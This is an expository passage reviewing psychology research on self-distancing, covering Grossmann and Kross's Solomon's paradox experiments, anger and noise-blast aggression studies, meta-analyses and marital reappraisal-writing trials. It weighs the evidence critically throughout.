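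Anna might write: "Anna is angry because Tom said no before she had finished. She had been up since five. She doesn't know what he has heard about the fall." The facts haven't changed, but Anna is now one of two people in the story, and it is easier to notice what each of them doesn't know.

The usual explanation is that people immersed in a quarrel concentrate on their immediate feelings, so they pay less attention to other people's views and to what may happen later. When people know the details of a particular case, they also tend to neglect how similar cases usually turn out. Anna knows that most brothers and sisters make up eventually, but she is unlikely to think of it while going over Tom's exact words.

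In their second experiment, Grossmann and Kross gave the infidelity story to 120 more students and varied two things: whose partner had been unfaithful, and which pronouns the students used. Students in the "I" groups asked "Why am I feeling this way?", even when they were imagining themselves in their friend's place. The others used a name and third-person pronouns. Frank and MacDonald (2018), who later re-analysed the data, give these average scores:

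| | Own problem | Friend's problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and "me" | −0.58 (31 students) | 0.20 (33 students) |
| Name and "he" or "she" | 0.15 (26 students) | 0.35 (25 students) |

In planned comparisons, students who used "I" about their own problem scored lower than the two friend groups combined (ηp² = .12) and lower than those who used their own name (ηp² = .06, *p* = .007). Students who used their own name did not differ significantly from the two friend groups (ηp² = .004). Pronouns made no clear difference to reasoning about a friend.

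Grossmann and Kross's title states that self-distancing "eliminates" the asymmetry, which is too strong. Failing to find a difference between 26 people and 58 people does not show that none exists. The gap between the "I" group and the friend groups was about 0.85 points. Self-distancing reduced the gap to about 0.1, but a rough calculation suggests that the true gap could be as high as 0.5.

Their third experiment supports a more modest claim, that self-distancing narrows the gap. In it, 469 American adults (267 aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80) read about a betrayal involving friends or family. When they used "I", people again reasoned less wisely about their own problem than about someone else's (ηp² = .05), and using their own name again helped (ηp² = .015). Older people showed the same gap as younger people and benefited as much from self-distancing. But this time a small gap remained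 after self-distancing, just short of statistical significance (*p* = .071).

When the researchers pooled the two experiments, they estimated the remaining gap at *d* = 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That interval includes no gap, but also one as large as in the first experiment. The data show that self-distancing reduces the asymmetry, but not whether it removes it.

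One weakness of the third experiment is that it measured intellectual humility only by how important people thought it was to have more information. People also rated how certain they were of their answers, which is probably the most direct test of intellectual humility in the questionnaire, but the researchers left those ratings out because they had almost no relation to the other answers.

### Re-analysis and replication

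Frank and MacDonald checked whether the data from the second experiment produced the published numbers. At first they could not rebuild the combined score, because they could not identify the variable for the number of outcomes each student listed. The original authors told them which one it was and acknowledged that their method of combining the answers had dropped five students who had no usable entry for that item. "I guess I screwed up when calculating the factor score," one author wrote. The main results therefore describe 115 people, not 120. The published notes mention the five missing entries but not that these students had no overall score.

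With that help, Frank and MacDonald reproduced the gap between the "I" group and the friend groups exactly. For the two comparisons between pronouns, their software gave values different from the published ones. A colleague ran the original authors' code in SPSS, the program they had used, and got the published figures, but nobody found out why the two programs gave different results. Frank and MacDonald judged that none of this affected the article's conclusions. However, they did not set out to check the comparison behind the word "eliminates".

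Such problems are common. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues, 2021), a larger check that Frank and MacDonald also worked on, covered 25 articles from the same journal. The team reproduced the targeted results in nine articles without help and in six more with help from the original authors.

Re-analysis can catch mistakes in calculation, but because it uses the same students, it can't rule out that chance put some unusually stubborn people in the "I" group. Finding out whether the result holds up requires a replication with new participants.

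Two later papers, *The Wisdom in Virtue* (Huynh, Oakes and colleagues, 2017) and *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (2022), tested the gap on new participants. People recalled a real relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's, and then rated how useful various wise-reasoning strategies would be for resolving the conflict.

| Experiment | People | Conflict | Gap (ηp²) |
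|---|---|---|---|
| Grossmann and Kross, Study 1 | 104 | Imagined infidelity | .25 |
| Grossmann and Kross, Study 2 | 120 | Imagined infidelity | .12 |
| Grossmann and Kross, Study 3 | 469 | Imagined betrayal | .05 |
| Huynh and colleagues, Study 1 | 267 | Real, recalled | .05 |
| Huynh and colleagues, Study 2 | 356 | Real, recalled | .01 (*p* = .099) |
| *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* | 399 | Real, recalled | .03 |

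The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the later gaps are clearly much smaller than the first. In Huynh and colleagues' second study, everyone rated both kinds of conflict, and the averages were nearly equal, at 3.85 out of 5 for a friend's conflict and 3.79 for their own. The 2022 paper suggests that longer questionnaires may produce smaller gaps, and that people may know a strategy is useful without using it in their own quarrels. The second explanation is plausible, but small early experiments also often overestimate effects. I would read the table as showing a real but modest gap if the two later papers had measured how people reason rather than what they endorse. The evidence on actual reasoning still comes mainly from the original team.

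The pronoun instruction has had less outside testing than the gap. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of it.

### Virtue, mood and missing information

Huynh and colleagues tested whether some people escape Solomon's paradox. They measured "pursuit of virtue" with five statements, such as "I would like to contribute to others or the surrounding world". In their first study, students who agreed more strongly rated wise reasoning as more useful for their own conflicts than other students did, but not for a friend's. As a result, students who scored low on pursuit of virtue rated wise reasoning as clearly more useful for a friend's conflicts than for their own, while those who scored high showed no significant difference.

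The second study was less convincing. The article originally reported the same pattern as statistically significant (*p* = .032), but a published correction changed the figure to .067 after the researchers found a mistake in how they had standardised the scores. They had also tried to increase people's pursuit of virtue by having them affirm their values, but this had no effect on wise reasoning, so the link is only a correlation. "Low" is also relative here, since few people disagree that they would like to use the best in themselves, and the students' average virtue score was 4.43 out of 5.

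*The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* tested whether mood and self-transcendence, a sense of being less confined to oneself and more connected to other things, help explain the gap in wise reasoning. People who recalled their own conflict reported slightly less positive emotion than those who recalled a friend's (2.99 against 3.17 out of 5) and slightly less self-transcendence (2.94 against 3.03 out of 4). Negative emotion did not differ. Together, mood and self-transcendence accounted for about 0.07 of the 0.23-point gap. Participants rated their mood after rating the wise-reasoning strategies, so the data can't show whether mood influenced reasoning or the reverse.

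The same paper raises the simpler possibility that people know much more about their own quarrels. Someone who has heard only one side of a friend's quarrel lacks information and is right to admit it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Grossmann and Kross found a gap with imagined stories that gave both groups the same few facts. But it could explain part of the gap in everyday life, and that part would not be a failure of wisdom.

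### Diary training

Having people think for a minute about an imaginary betrayal provides little evidence about whether self-distancing helps with real quarrels. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) had 555 people practise self-distancing in diaries. Before and after the training, participants recalled a recent social conflict or irritating encounter and wrote down their thoughts about it. Raters who did not know which training a person had received scored the texts for wise reasoning from 1 to 5. Nobody told participants which pronouns to use in these two tests, so the researchers could see whether the practice carried over to a new conflict.

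In the first experiment, 149 Canadians kept a diary for four weeks. Half wrote about a social event of the day in the third person and half in the first person. They completed about nine training entries on average, because they trained only on days with a suitable event. Scores rose significantly more in the third-person group (0.13 points) than in the first-person group (0.02 points; *p* = .007), but the groups did not differ significantly after the training (*p* = .320). The third-person group appears to have started slightly behind and finished slightly ahead, so the significant result depends on comparing changes in scores.

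The second experiment had 406 American and Canadian participants, lasted a week and added a third group, who kept a diary without any instruction about pronouns. This group matters because writing "I" as often as possible might make people more self-absorbed than usual, which would make the third-person group look good by comparison. That does not seem to have happened:

| Diary group | Rise in wise reasoning |
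|---|---|
| Third person | 0.31 |
| First person | 0.16 |
| No pronoun instruction | 0.13 |

After the training, the third-person group scored higher than each of the others (*p* = .045 for both comparisons), but the difference was small (*d* ≈ 0.16). The other groups improved about half as much as the third-person group. That shared improvement could have come from keeping any diary, or just from taking the same test twice. The experiment had no group without a diary, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

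Intellectual humility, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a resolution improved in both experiments, while recognizing change and searching for compromise improved only in the second. The researchers tested people a week after the training in the first experiment and a day after it in the second, so neither experiment shows a lasting change in how people reason.

Grossmann and colleagues also report a supplementary finding from a survey a month after the first experiment. People who had practised self-distancing felt more positive towards those close to them when conflicts arose, and their feelings during disagreements came closer to what they had predicted. This would matter more to most people than a rater's score, but it comes from one follow-up of one experiment. The researchers say the training needs independent replication before they can be confident in it.

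They add that writing about oneself in the third person does not always help. Julius Caesar wrote this way about his wars, and people can use it to promote themselves. A further experiment supported their view that third-person writing is less likely to bring wisdom when the writer aims to impress an audience.

### Does distance make thinking more abstract?

One explanation of self-distancing comes from *construal-level theory*, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are less likely or further away in time, in space or from themselves. For example, people might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about shoes and taxis if the wedding is tomorrow. If this is right, using her own name gives Anna distance and so makes her think more abstractly, which helps her focus on what she and Tom both want for their mother rather than on his tone of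 voice.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychological distance leads people to think more abstractly, using 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of everyday actions. For locking a door, the concrete choice was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". A positive *d* means that people chose more abstract descriptions when the action was more distant, as the theory predicts.

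| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | A 95 or 5 per cent chance of helping a friend move | 0.03 |
| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to oneself | −0.27 |

The original experiments had found effects of 0.92 for time and 0.55 for space. Weak manipulations are unlikely to explain the difference, because separate checks showed that the far versions felt much more distant than the near ones.

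The result for social distance was the opposite of the prediction because of a confound. People see the abstract descriptions as more flattering, and they chose flattering descriptions more often for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues accounted for this, the effect fell to 0.006.

These results considerably weaken the abstraction explanation. If a year's delay hardly changes how abstractly people think, there is little reason to assume that switching from "I" to "Anna" does. The design of the 2014 experiments also counts against it. Calderon and colleagues' measure treats the reason for an action as abstract and the way of doing it as concrete, but Grossmann and Kross told both pronoun groups to ask *why* they felt as they did. The question therefore cannot explain why one group reasoned more wisely.

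But the results do not refute the effect of self-distancing, which could be real even if a popular explanation of it is wrong. Calderon and colleagues did not ask participants to think about their own quarrels, refer to themselves by name, or reason about a conflict. Their social experiment compared two imaginary strangers rather than two ways of looking at oneself. Their single measure of abstraction also covers only part of what the theory means by the word.

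The diary experiments offer another possible explanation. After a month of third-person writing, people used "we" and "us" more, relative to "I" and "me", when they described a new conflict. This broader focus accounted statistically for about 14 per cent of their growth in wise reasoning, and greater calm may account for some of the rest. Researchers would have to test the abstraction explanation directly by giving people the pronoun instruction and then measuring both how abstractly and how wisely they think about the same quarrel.

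## Self-distancing, anger and aggression after provocation

The diary experiments tested self-distancing hours or days after a quarrel. People are most likely to retaliate in the first few minutes after an insult, so the technique would be much more useful if it also worked then.

### Four responses to an insult

Suppose Tom tells Anna on the telephone that she just wants their mother out of the way, and then hangs up. She could respond in at least four ways:

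| Response | What Anna does | Predicted effect on her anger |
|---|---|---|
| Reliving it | Replays the call from inside and dwells on how hurt she is | Stays high or rises |
| Distraction | Does a crossword | Falls, then returns when she thinks of the call again |
| Suppression | Tells herself not to be angry | Changes little |
| Reviewing it as an observer | Pictures the call from across the room and asks why Anna feels as she does | Falls, and stays lower because she has thought the call through |

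The evidence against reliving is fairly consistent. *Downregulation of Anger by Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions (MCII)* describes an earlier experiment in which people who ruminated (kept going over their feelings) were angrier than people who distracted themselves. Miu, Nechita and colleagues (2025), in *Anger and emotion regulation strategies*, pooled 81 studies and found more anger among people who ruminate or suppress their feelings, and less among those who accept or reappraise them. They could not analyse distraction. The pooled findings are correlations, so anger may also lead people to ruminate.

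Researchers know less about which habits of handling emotion help prevent aggression than about which are harmful. In *Emotion Regulation and Aggression*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025) combined results from 252,605 people. Harmful habits correlated with aggression at .33. The correlation for helpful habits was only −.09, and it was no longer significant after a correction for bias.

*Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* notes that trying to suppress anger usually fails, while distraction can reduce it. Reappraisal, or thinking about the event differently, may work better than distraction. In an experiment in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, people who reappraised a provocation were less angry than people who distracted themselves, both just after it and during a later negotiation. The test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.6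 each time. The groups did not differ in anger during a writing task in between.

### The anagram experiments

*Flies on the wall are less aggressive* (Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman, 2012) tested whether people can distance themselves immediately after a provocation. Healio's *‘Self-distancing’ effective at reducing anger in the moment* (2012) and Ohio State University's *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions* (2012) describe the procedure.

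In the first experiment, 94 college students thought they were taking part in research on music and problem solving. While intense classical music played, they had seven seconds to solve each of 14 hard anagrams and give the answer over an intercom. The experimenter kept interrupting to tell them to speak up, and finally snapped, "Can't you follow directions? Speak louder!"

Under the pretext of another task, all the students then replayed the scene in their minds for 45 seconds. The researchers had randomly assigned them to three groups:

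- Self-immersed (28 students): they saw the scene again through their own eyes and analysed their feelings.
- Self-distanced (30 students): they moved back until they could watch it happen to "the distant you", and analysed their feelings.
- Control (36 students): they had no instructions about viewpoint or about analysing their feelings.

To measure aggressive thoughts, the researchers had students complete 21 word fragments. Bottom Line, a consumer publisher, gives the example of a fragment that can become "kiss", "kite" or "kill". Students also rated their anger, irritation, annoyance and hostility. The self-distanced group had fewer aggressive thoughts (*p* < .01) and felt less angry (*p* < .05) than the other groups.

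The second experiment measured behaviour. This time the insults seemed to come from a student of the same sex who was working with the participant from another room. After the 45-second replay, participants played 25 rounds of a reaction-time game against this supposed partner. The winner of each round chose the loudness and length of a noise blast that the loser heard through headphones. The 26 self-distanced students chose milder blasts than the 27 self-immersed students and the 33 controls (*p* < .001). Ohio State University reports a sample of 95 rather than 86, so the researchers presumably excluded nine people from the analysis.

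If these *p*-values compare the self-distanced group with the other two combined, the differences were at least 0.6 standard deviations for aggressive thoughts, 0.4 for anger and 0.8 for noise. These effects are large for 45 seconds of imagination, and are probably overestimates because the samples were small.

Students in the control group replayed the insult too, so the experiments show that self-distancing is better than other ways of replaying it, but not that it is better than not replaying it at all. Mischkowski told Ohio State University that anger returns once a distraction ends. This may be true, but neither experiment included a distraction group or followed people long enough to see whether the self-distanced students stayed calm.

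### Forty athletes

The closest follow-up is *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes* (Michel-Kröhler, Kaurin and colleagues, 2021). Forty German athletes played a similar noise game against an opponent who appeared to be on a webcam but was a recording. Each athlete played 30 rounds while self-immersed and 30 while self-distanced, and half started with each condition. Before each set, they wrote about their current situation and about a time when someone had made them angry, using "I" for the self-immersed set and their own name for the self-distanced set.

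Each athlete was tested in both conditions, which makes a small sample more informative. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average blast was 5.22 when athletes were self-immersed and 4.66 when they were self-distanced (*d* = 0.33, *p* = .014). The range of uncertainty for the difference was 0.12 to 0.99 points. Unpleasant feelings in general rose during the self-immersed rounds but not during the self-distanced ones. Anger rose in both, and the two increases did not differ significantly (*p* = .292).

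The gap in aggression appeared in the first round of each set, before the opponent had sent any noise in that set (4.48 against 3.41). So self-distancing may have made the athletes less aggressive from the start instead of helping them cope with provocation. Writing "I get very angry" may also have made people angrier. The experiment had no neutral condition to separate these explanations. Earlier provocation may also have affected the first-round scores, because half of them came after 30 rounds against the same unpleasant opponent.

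Michel-Kröhler and colleagues also compared the athletes with 40 psychology students of similar age, sex and temper who had done the same task. The students showed nearly the same overall gap (3.38 against 2.81), but it appeared only after the first round. When the researchers analysed both samples together, anger did rise less during self-distancing (*p* = .016). Many athletes had doubts about the opponent; on average, they rated the set-up's credibility at only 3.18 out of 5.

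Wallace-Hadrill and Kamboj (2016), in *The Impact of Perspective Change As a Cognitive Reappraisal Strategy on Affect*, reviewed six studies of anger, including the anagram research, and five favoured taking an observer's view. In the sixth, which had about 15 people per group, anger rose when people analysed a memory as an observer.

Larger experiments on negative feelings in general have had mixed results. *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation* reports two experiments in which distanced self-talk weakened emotional reactions to bad experiences of varying intensity. In another experiment, 355 Americans wrote about an unresolved quarrel with a partner, friend or relative. Writing in the second or third person increased their positive feelings, but it didn't reduce their negative feelings any more than writing in the first person did.

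### How large is the effect?

Three meta-analyses give quite different average effects. *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults* (Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 experiments with 2,397 people and found a *g* of 0.19. Another, of 48 studies, found −0.26, where the minus sign means weaker emotion. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) found 0.52, but here a positive sign means weaker emotion.

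The table gives all the figures as improvements. It also includes the two results from *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024), which covered 154 studies and 10,189 people. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Method | *g* | Share doing better than the comparison group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distanced reflection on a past stressor (25 experiments) | 0.19 | 58% |
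| Self-distancing in general (48 studies) | 0.26 | 60% |
| Any kind of psychological distance (230 effects) | 0.52 | 70% |
| Calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation | 0.63 | 74% |
| Arousing activities, such as hitting a bag and jogging | 0.02 | 51% |

The first two estimates are compatible, since their 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.05 to 0.33 and 0.15 to 0.36) overlap a good deal. Murdoch and colleagues included only adults reflecting on stressful events from their own lives, while the larger analysis covered emotional responses more broadly. The larger analysis also found stronger effects when people combined an observer's view with writing or talking than when they only pictured the scene or only changed pronouns. Kucuktas and St Jacques (2024) found a similar effect, −0.255, across 12 publications on shifting to an observer's view of a memory.

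The estimate of 0.52 covers a wider class of methods, including thinking of an event as far away in time or space. It also combines different kinds of emotion. In that analysis, distancing reduced basic emotions, which include anger, by 0.64, but self-conscious emotions, such as guilt, by only 0.29.

The estimate of 0.52 may also be too high because it draws partly on research inspired by construal-level theory, which did badly in the 27-country test by Calderon and colleagues. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies from that literature with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. Neither project focused on emotion, but the failures suggest that published effects in this area tend to be inflated.

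For someone like Anna, who is thinking about a real quarrel, an effect size of 0.2 to 0.3 is probably the better guide. Even that may be too high, because Murdoch and colleagues had concerns about the experiments' quality and risk of bias. An experiment with 30 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in eight.

Calming activities look more effective than self-distancing, but the comparison is indirect. The anger-management review includes treatment in group and individual sessions, while many self-distancing experiments give people a single brief instruction. Anna could do both, by breathing slowly for a few minutes and then picturing the call from across the room.

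In the review, arousing activities made no difference to anger on average, though their effects varied and they included jogging as well as hitting things. This result contradicts the popular idea that people should let their anger out, but it does not quite support Bushman's stronger claim to Ohio State University that immersing oneself in anger "backfires".

Inducing joy or compassion before a provocation may not reduce anger or aggression either. It reduced neither in *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, but the provocation was mild and raised average anger only from 1.13 to 1.36.

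### Are noise blasts real aggression?

The behavioural evidence on provocation depends heavily on the noise game. Elson et al. (2014) trace it to a 1967 experiment in which the winner set the strength of an electric shock. Later researchers switched to noise because it is easier to use and raises fewer ethical problems.

The game captures part of what people ordinarily mean by aggression. Players choose to do something unpleasant to someone they believe will feel it. In the 2012 experiment, that person had just insulted them, so loud blasts look like retaliation and not just a bad mood. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, which recently used the game, describes it as having good concurrent validity, meaning that scores correlate with real-world aggressive behaviour.

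Critics dispute this, saying nobody has shown that people who send louder blasts are more violent outside the laboratory. They also object to how researchers score the game. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* cites a count of more than 150 scoring methods, and so many options give researchers more chances to find a significant result. But the same article found that the choice of method only slightly changed how scores related to personality.

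A more basic problem is that the rules permit and even encourage retaliation. Players cannot apologise, ask what the other person meant or leave the room. Real couples played face to face in *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, which removes the imaginary opponent but not this limitation. The game is probably a fair measure of petty retaliation that carries no penalty. A milder blast makes it more plausible that Anna would not send Tom a nasty text message, but it is weak evidence about serious violence.

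### Cooler or wiser?

Even if self-distancing reliably reduces anger, it may not improve judgment. Anna could calm down and still book the care home without telling Tom. She could also stay angry and be right, for example if Tom had been taking their mother's money.

The existing evidence mostly does not connect these two claims. The infidelity and diary experiments measured wise reasoning in people who had not just been provoked. The anagram and athlete experiments provoked people and measured their feelings and behaviour, but did not score their reasoning.

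Some results do suggest that self-distancing improves judgment. Bremner, in a University of Michigan dissertation, found that writing about oneself as "you", "he" or "she" reduces the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. Anna makes this mistake when she decides that Tom has been selfish since he was ten.

Other experiments did not find that self-distancing broadened or deepened thinking. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (West, 2018), it did not widen the range of thoughts and actions that 293 Duke University students considered after a bad experience with another person. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, participants who distanced themselves from an everyday event felt further away from it (*d* = 0.50) but were no more likely to see it in a new way. They also reported more retelling of what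 had happened, whereas the usual explanation of self-distancing predicts less.

The most awkward result comes from *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* (Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues, 2022). In three experiments, 774 people played the dictator game, in which one player divides money with a stranger who has no say. People who thought about the decision in the third person kept $7.30 out of $10, while those who used "I" kept $6.78 (*d* = 0.20, *p* = .005). The largest experiment found almost no difference. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their reasoning, and those using the third person wrote less about moral principles such as fairness.

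Gainsburg and colleagues call keeping the money rational because the game is anonymous and the stranger can never pay the player back. Keeping it is harder to call wise if wisdom includes giving weight to other people's interests. Self-distancing may help people see their own goals more clearly without improving those goals.

To show that self-distancing improves judgment after a provocation, researchers would have to provoke people and then randomly assign them to self-distancing, first-person reflection or slow breathing. The breathing group is essential because slow breathing should calm people without changing their viewpoint. If the self-distancing group reasoned better than equally calm people in the breathing group, taking an observer's view would be helping in some way beyond calming people down. If it reasoned no better, calming down would be enough to explain the benefit.

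Raters who did not know which group each participant was in could score the reasoning, but researchers would need to check the scores against facts. They could ask participants to guess what the other person had wanted, then ask that person. Some of the disputes should call for a concession and others for standing firm, since otherwise people who always give in would look wise. The experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, compared with about 30 per group in the 2012 experiments.

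## Wise reasoning in close relationships

Anna will have to deal with Tom again, whatever he said on the telephone. A quarrel between strangers goes well enough if nobody retaliates, but siblings, partners and close friends usually want more than that. Researchers have measured at least five things that could count as a good outcome:

- *Warmth*: how positive and close the two people feel towards each other afterwards.
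- *Forgiveness*: whether the injured person lets go of resentment.
- *Repair*: whether the person who did wrong admits it, apologises and makes up for it.
- *Satisfaction*: how happy people are with the result, with the way the quarrel went, or with the relationship as a whole.
- *Safety*: whether the harm stops.

One of these outcomes often occurs without the others. Anna could forgive Tom although he never apologises, or Tom could apologise and still leave all the caring to her. They might feel closer than they have for years because they have stopped mentioning their mother. Most seriously, a relationship can be warm but unsafe. Someone whose partner shoves them during arguments may love and forgive that partner and rate the relationship highly, yet still be in danger. A researcher who measured only warmth would miss that danger and count the relationship as a success.

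### Thinking about a quarrel before it happens

Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann measured people's reasoning before a conflict took place, because people may misremember how they thought during a past quarrel. Ellwood (2020) describes their two longitudinal studies in *Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict*.

In the first study, 243 people described a conflict they expected to have in the next two weeks. They rated how positive and close they felt towards the other person, and answered questions about the five aspects of wise reasoning that the SWIS covers. Two weeks later, 196 of them reported that the conflict had happened. Those who had reasoned more wisely beforehand now felt more positive and closer to the other person. They were also more satisfied with how the conflict had unfolded and found more meaning in it.

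The second study, with 234 people, had a similar design. Wiser reasoners again found more meaning in the conflict, and they also thought it had been fairer, meaning that they felt supported, valued, respected and understood. In both studies, wise reasoning was linked to warmth indirectly, through the meaning people found. Ellwood reports the direction of these links but not their size, so they could be too small to notice in daily life.

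Wise reasoning did not directly predict a better result in either study. Peetz and Grossmann suggest that it may help people reflect on their experiences without improving the experiences themselves. That would still be valuable, but a person can find meaning in a quarrel that settled nothing, and can feel closer to someone who will soon repeat the behavior that caused it.

Other causes could explain the link with warmth. As in the German diary study, some people are easier both to reason wisely about and to like. Researchers can partly address this by using the initial closeness ratings to compare participants who started out equally fond of the other person, but those ratings do not capture how difficult the conflict was going to be. Participants also reported meaning and warmth at the same time, so they may have found the conflict meaningful because they felt close again. The researchers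 did not ask for the other person's view, and that person might have felt less respected than the participant did.

### What couples do while they argue

In *From a Distance* (2010), Ayduk and Kross looked at behaviour during a quarrel, with a focus on *spontaneous* self-distancing, which is how far people take an observer's view of a bad experience without being told to. In three studies, people who did this more were less upset when they thought about the experience, and in one of the studies they also had weaker cardiovascular reactions.

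In the third study, couples discussed a conflict in their relationship. People who tended to distance themselves did more to solve the problem and were less likely to answer their partner's negativity with their own.

The second of these findings matters because retaliation is one of the best-established signs of a marriage in trouble. One partner criticises the other's parenting, the other replies with an insult, and each reply gives the other partner a reason to go further. Psychologists call this *negative-affect reciprocity*. If one partner reliably doesn't retaliate, the escalation stops early.

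However, Ayduk and Kross did not assign anyone to self-distance. People may have found it easier to step back because their relationships were already calm, and an experiment is needed to rule this out.

### Twenty-one minutes of writing

In *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time*, Finkel et al. (2013) ran such an experiment on 120 married couples from the Chicago area. Participants were 40 years old on average (range 20 to 79), and the average marriage had lasted 11 years. Every four months for two years, both partners rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second questionnaire on, they also summarized the facts of their worst disagreement since the previous questionnaire and rated how angry and distressed they were about it.

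Nothing else happened in the first year. At the start of the second, the researchers randomly chose half the couples to do an extra seven-minute writing task at months 12, 16 and 20. It had three parts:

1. Describe how "a neutral third party who wants the best for all involved" would think about the disagreement, and what good this person might find in it.
2. Name the obstacles to taking that view in the middle of an argument.
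3. Plan how to take it during disagreements over the next four months.

These couples received an email halfway between sessions to remind them of the task. The other couples received a friendly email that did not mention it.

The imagined observer is on both partners' side, while the observer in the anagram experiments only watches. This also distinguishes the imagined observer from a loyal friend, or a chatbot that sides with whoever is typing.

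Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second year it kept falling among the control couples but levelled off among those who did the writing (*p* = .001 for the difference between the slopes). The table shows the change every four months on scales from 1 to 7. The last column adds the estimated effect of the writing to the underlying decline.

| Measure | Starting level | Change without the writing | Change with the writing |
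|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6.00 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Love | 6.47 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Intimacy | 6.01 | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| Trust | 6.47 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Passion | 5.50 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Commitment | 6.76 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The writing had a statistically significant effect on every measure except commitment. Finkel et al. call the result "a spectacular return on investment", which is fair relative to the 21 minutes it took, but the effect was modest. When the researchers combined all six measures into one standardised score, the control couples lost 0.06 points every four months and the writing reduced this loss by 0.05, so it prevented a decline but did not improve the marriages. After a year, the two groups would differ by about 0.15 points, which is probably a little under a fifth of a standard deviation.

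Anger seems to explain part of the effect. Over the second year, couples who did the writing became less distressed about their conflicts than control couples did (*p* = .006). People whose distress fell tended to keep up their marital quality, though this link just missed significance (*p* = .057). A separate test of the whole path from writing through distress to marital quality was narrowly significant (95 per cent confidence interval 0.012 to 0.568). The reverse path, in which a better marriage led to less distress, was not significant. This is some evidence for the proposed order, but the researchers measured both changes over the same months, so they could not tell which came first.

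The experiment also cannot show which part of the exercise worked. Participants may have benefited from the observer's neutrality or goodwill, from making a plan, or from the reminders. They had also promised three times to try their best, which may have made them reluctant to report that their marriage was getting worse.

### Later trials

The closest follow-up with results is much shorter. For *Effects of a Brief Web-Based Interpersonal Conflict Cognitive Reappraisal Expressive-Writing Intervention*, Rodriguez, Stewart and Neighbors (2021) recruited 716 Americans who were living with a partner during the lockdown of May 2020. They randomly assigned each participant one of five writing tasks, including reappraising a conflict with their partner, venting their deepest feelings about such a conflict, reappraising a conflict with someone else, and writing about the laundry. Participants wrote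 once, for five to eight minutes, and answered questions about their conflicts two weeks later.

In *Want less conflict in your relationship?* (2025), written for general readers, Rodriguez says that people who took a neutral third party's view reported 30 per cent fewer disagreements than those who wrote from their own perspective, and 51.3 per cent fewer incidents of aggression such as yelling or hitting. The journal abstract makes a weaker claim, that the reappraisal group did better than "at least one of the control conditions" on disagreements, aggression and how relentless the conflicts were. Because each outcome had up to four comparison groups, doing better than one of them is a weak test. The results support Finkel et al. but do not replicate a year-long effect on marital quality.

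Another pair of experiments suggests that the neutral observer may not be needed. Dolan (2024), in *A surprisingly simple exercise can improve your relationship*, reports that Emily Britton, Denise Marigold and Ian McGregor first had 358 people in relationships either answer six broad questions about a recent conflict or fill in a personality questionnaire. The six questions included why the conflict had happened and how people should ideally handle such conflicts. Those who answered them became more confident about resolving the conflict and less distressed than those who filled in the questionnaire.

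In the second experiment, 411 people did either the simple version or one of two longer ones. The first added the neutral third party and the obstacles, and the second also added emotional validation, compassionate goals and concrete planning. All three groups improved, and neither longer version worked significantly better than the simple one, so thinking constructively about a quarrel may be enough in the short term. The researchers measured only immediate effects, mostly in people fairly happy with their partners, so the extra parts might still matter months later or in unhappier couples.

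*A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of a Brief Conflict Reappraisal Intervention* (2024) followed the original design more closely. In it, 140 couples with children under six took part in three writing sessions over nine weeks rather than a year. One aim was to find out whether such a programme was feasible and acceptable to parents.

### When forgiving has a cost

All these exercises encourage people to be less angry with their partners. That is good for them if the anger is out of proportion or the partner means well. But showing anger also lets the other person know that something has to change.

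The evidence on this point concerns forgiveness, which often accompanies wise reasoning but is distinct from it. In a diary study by Grossmann and colleagues, German participants were more forgiving about events they had reasoned about more wisely than usual.

The psychologist James McNulty argues that forgiveness can remove the consequences that discourage people from offending again, such as criticism, rejection and loneliness. In a seven-day diary study, *Forgiveness increases the likelihood of subsequent partner transgressions in marriage* (2010), newlyweds were more likely to report that their partner had behaved badly on days after forgiving that partner.

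McNulty (2011), in *The dark side of forgiveness*, followed newlywed couples in Ohio for four years. The partners of spouses who said they readily expressed forgiveness reported about the same levels of psychological and physical aggression throughout, while the partners of less forgiving spouses became less aggressive over time. Because one spouse reported the forgiveness and the other reported the aggression, one person's gloomy or cheerful outlook could not have produced the link.

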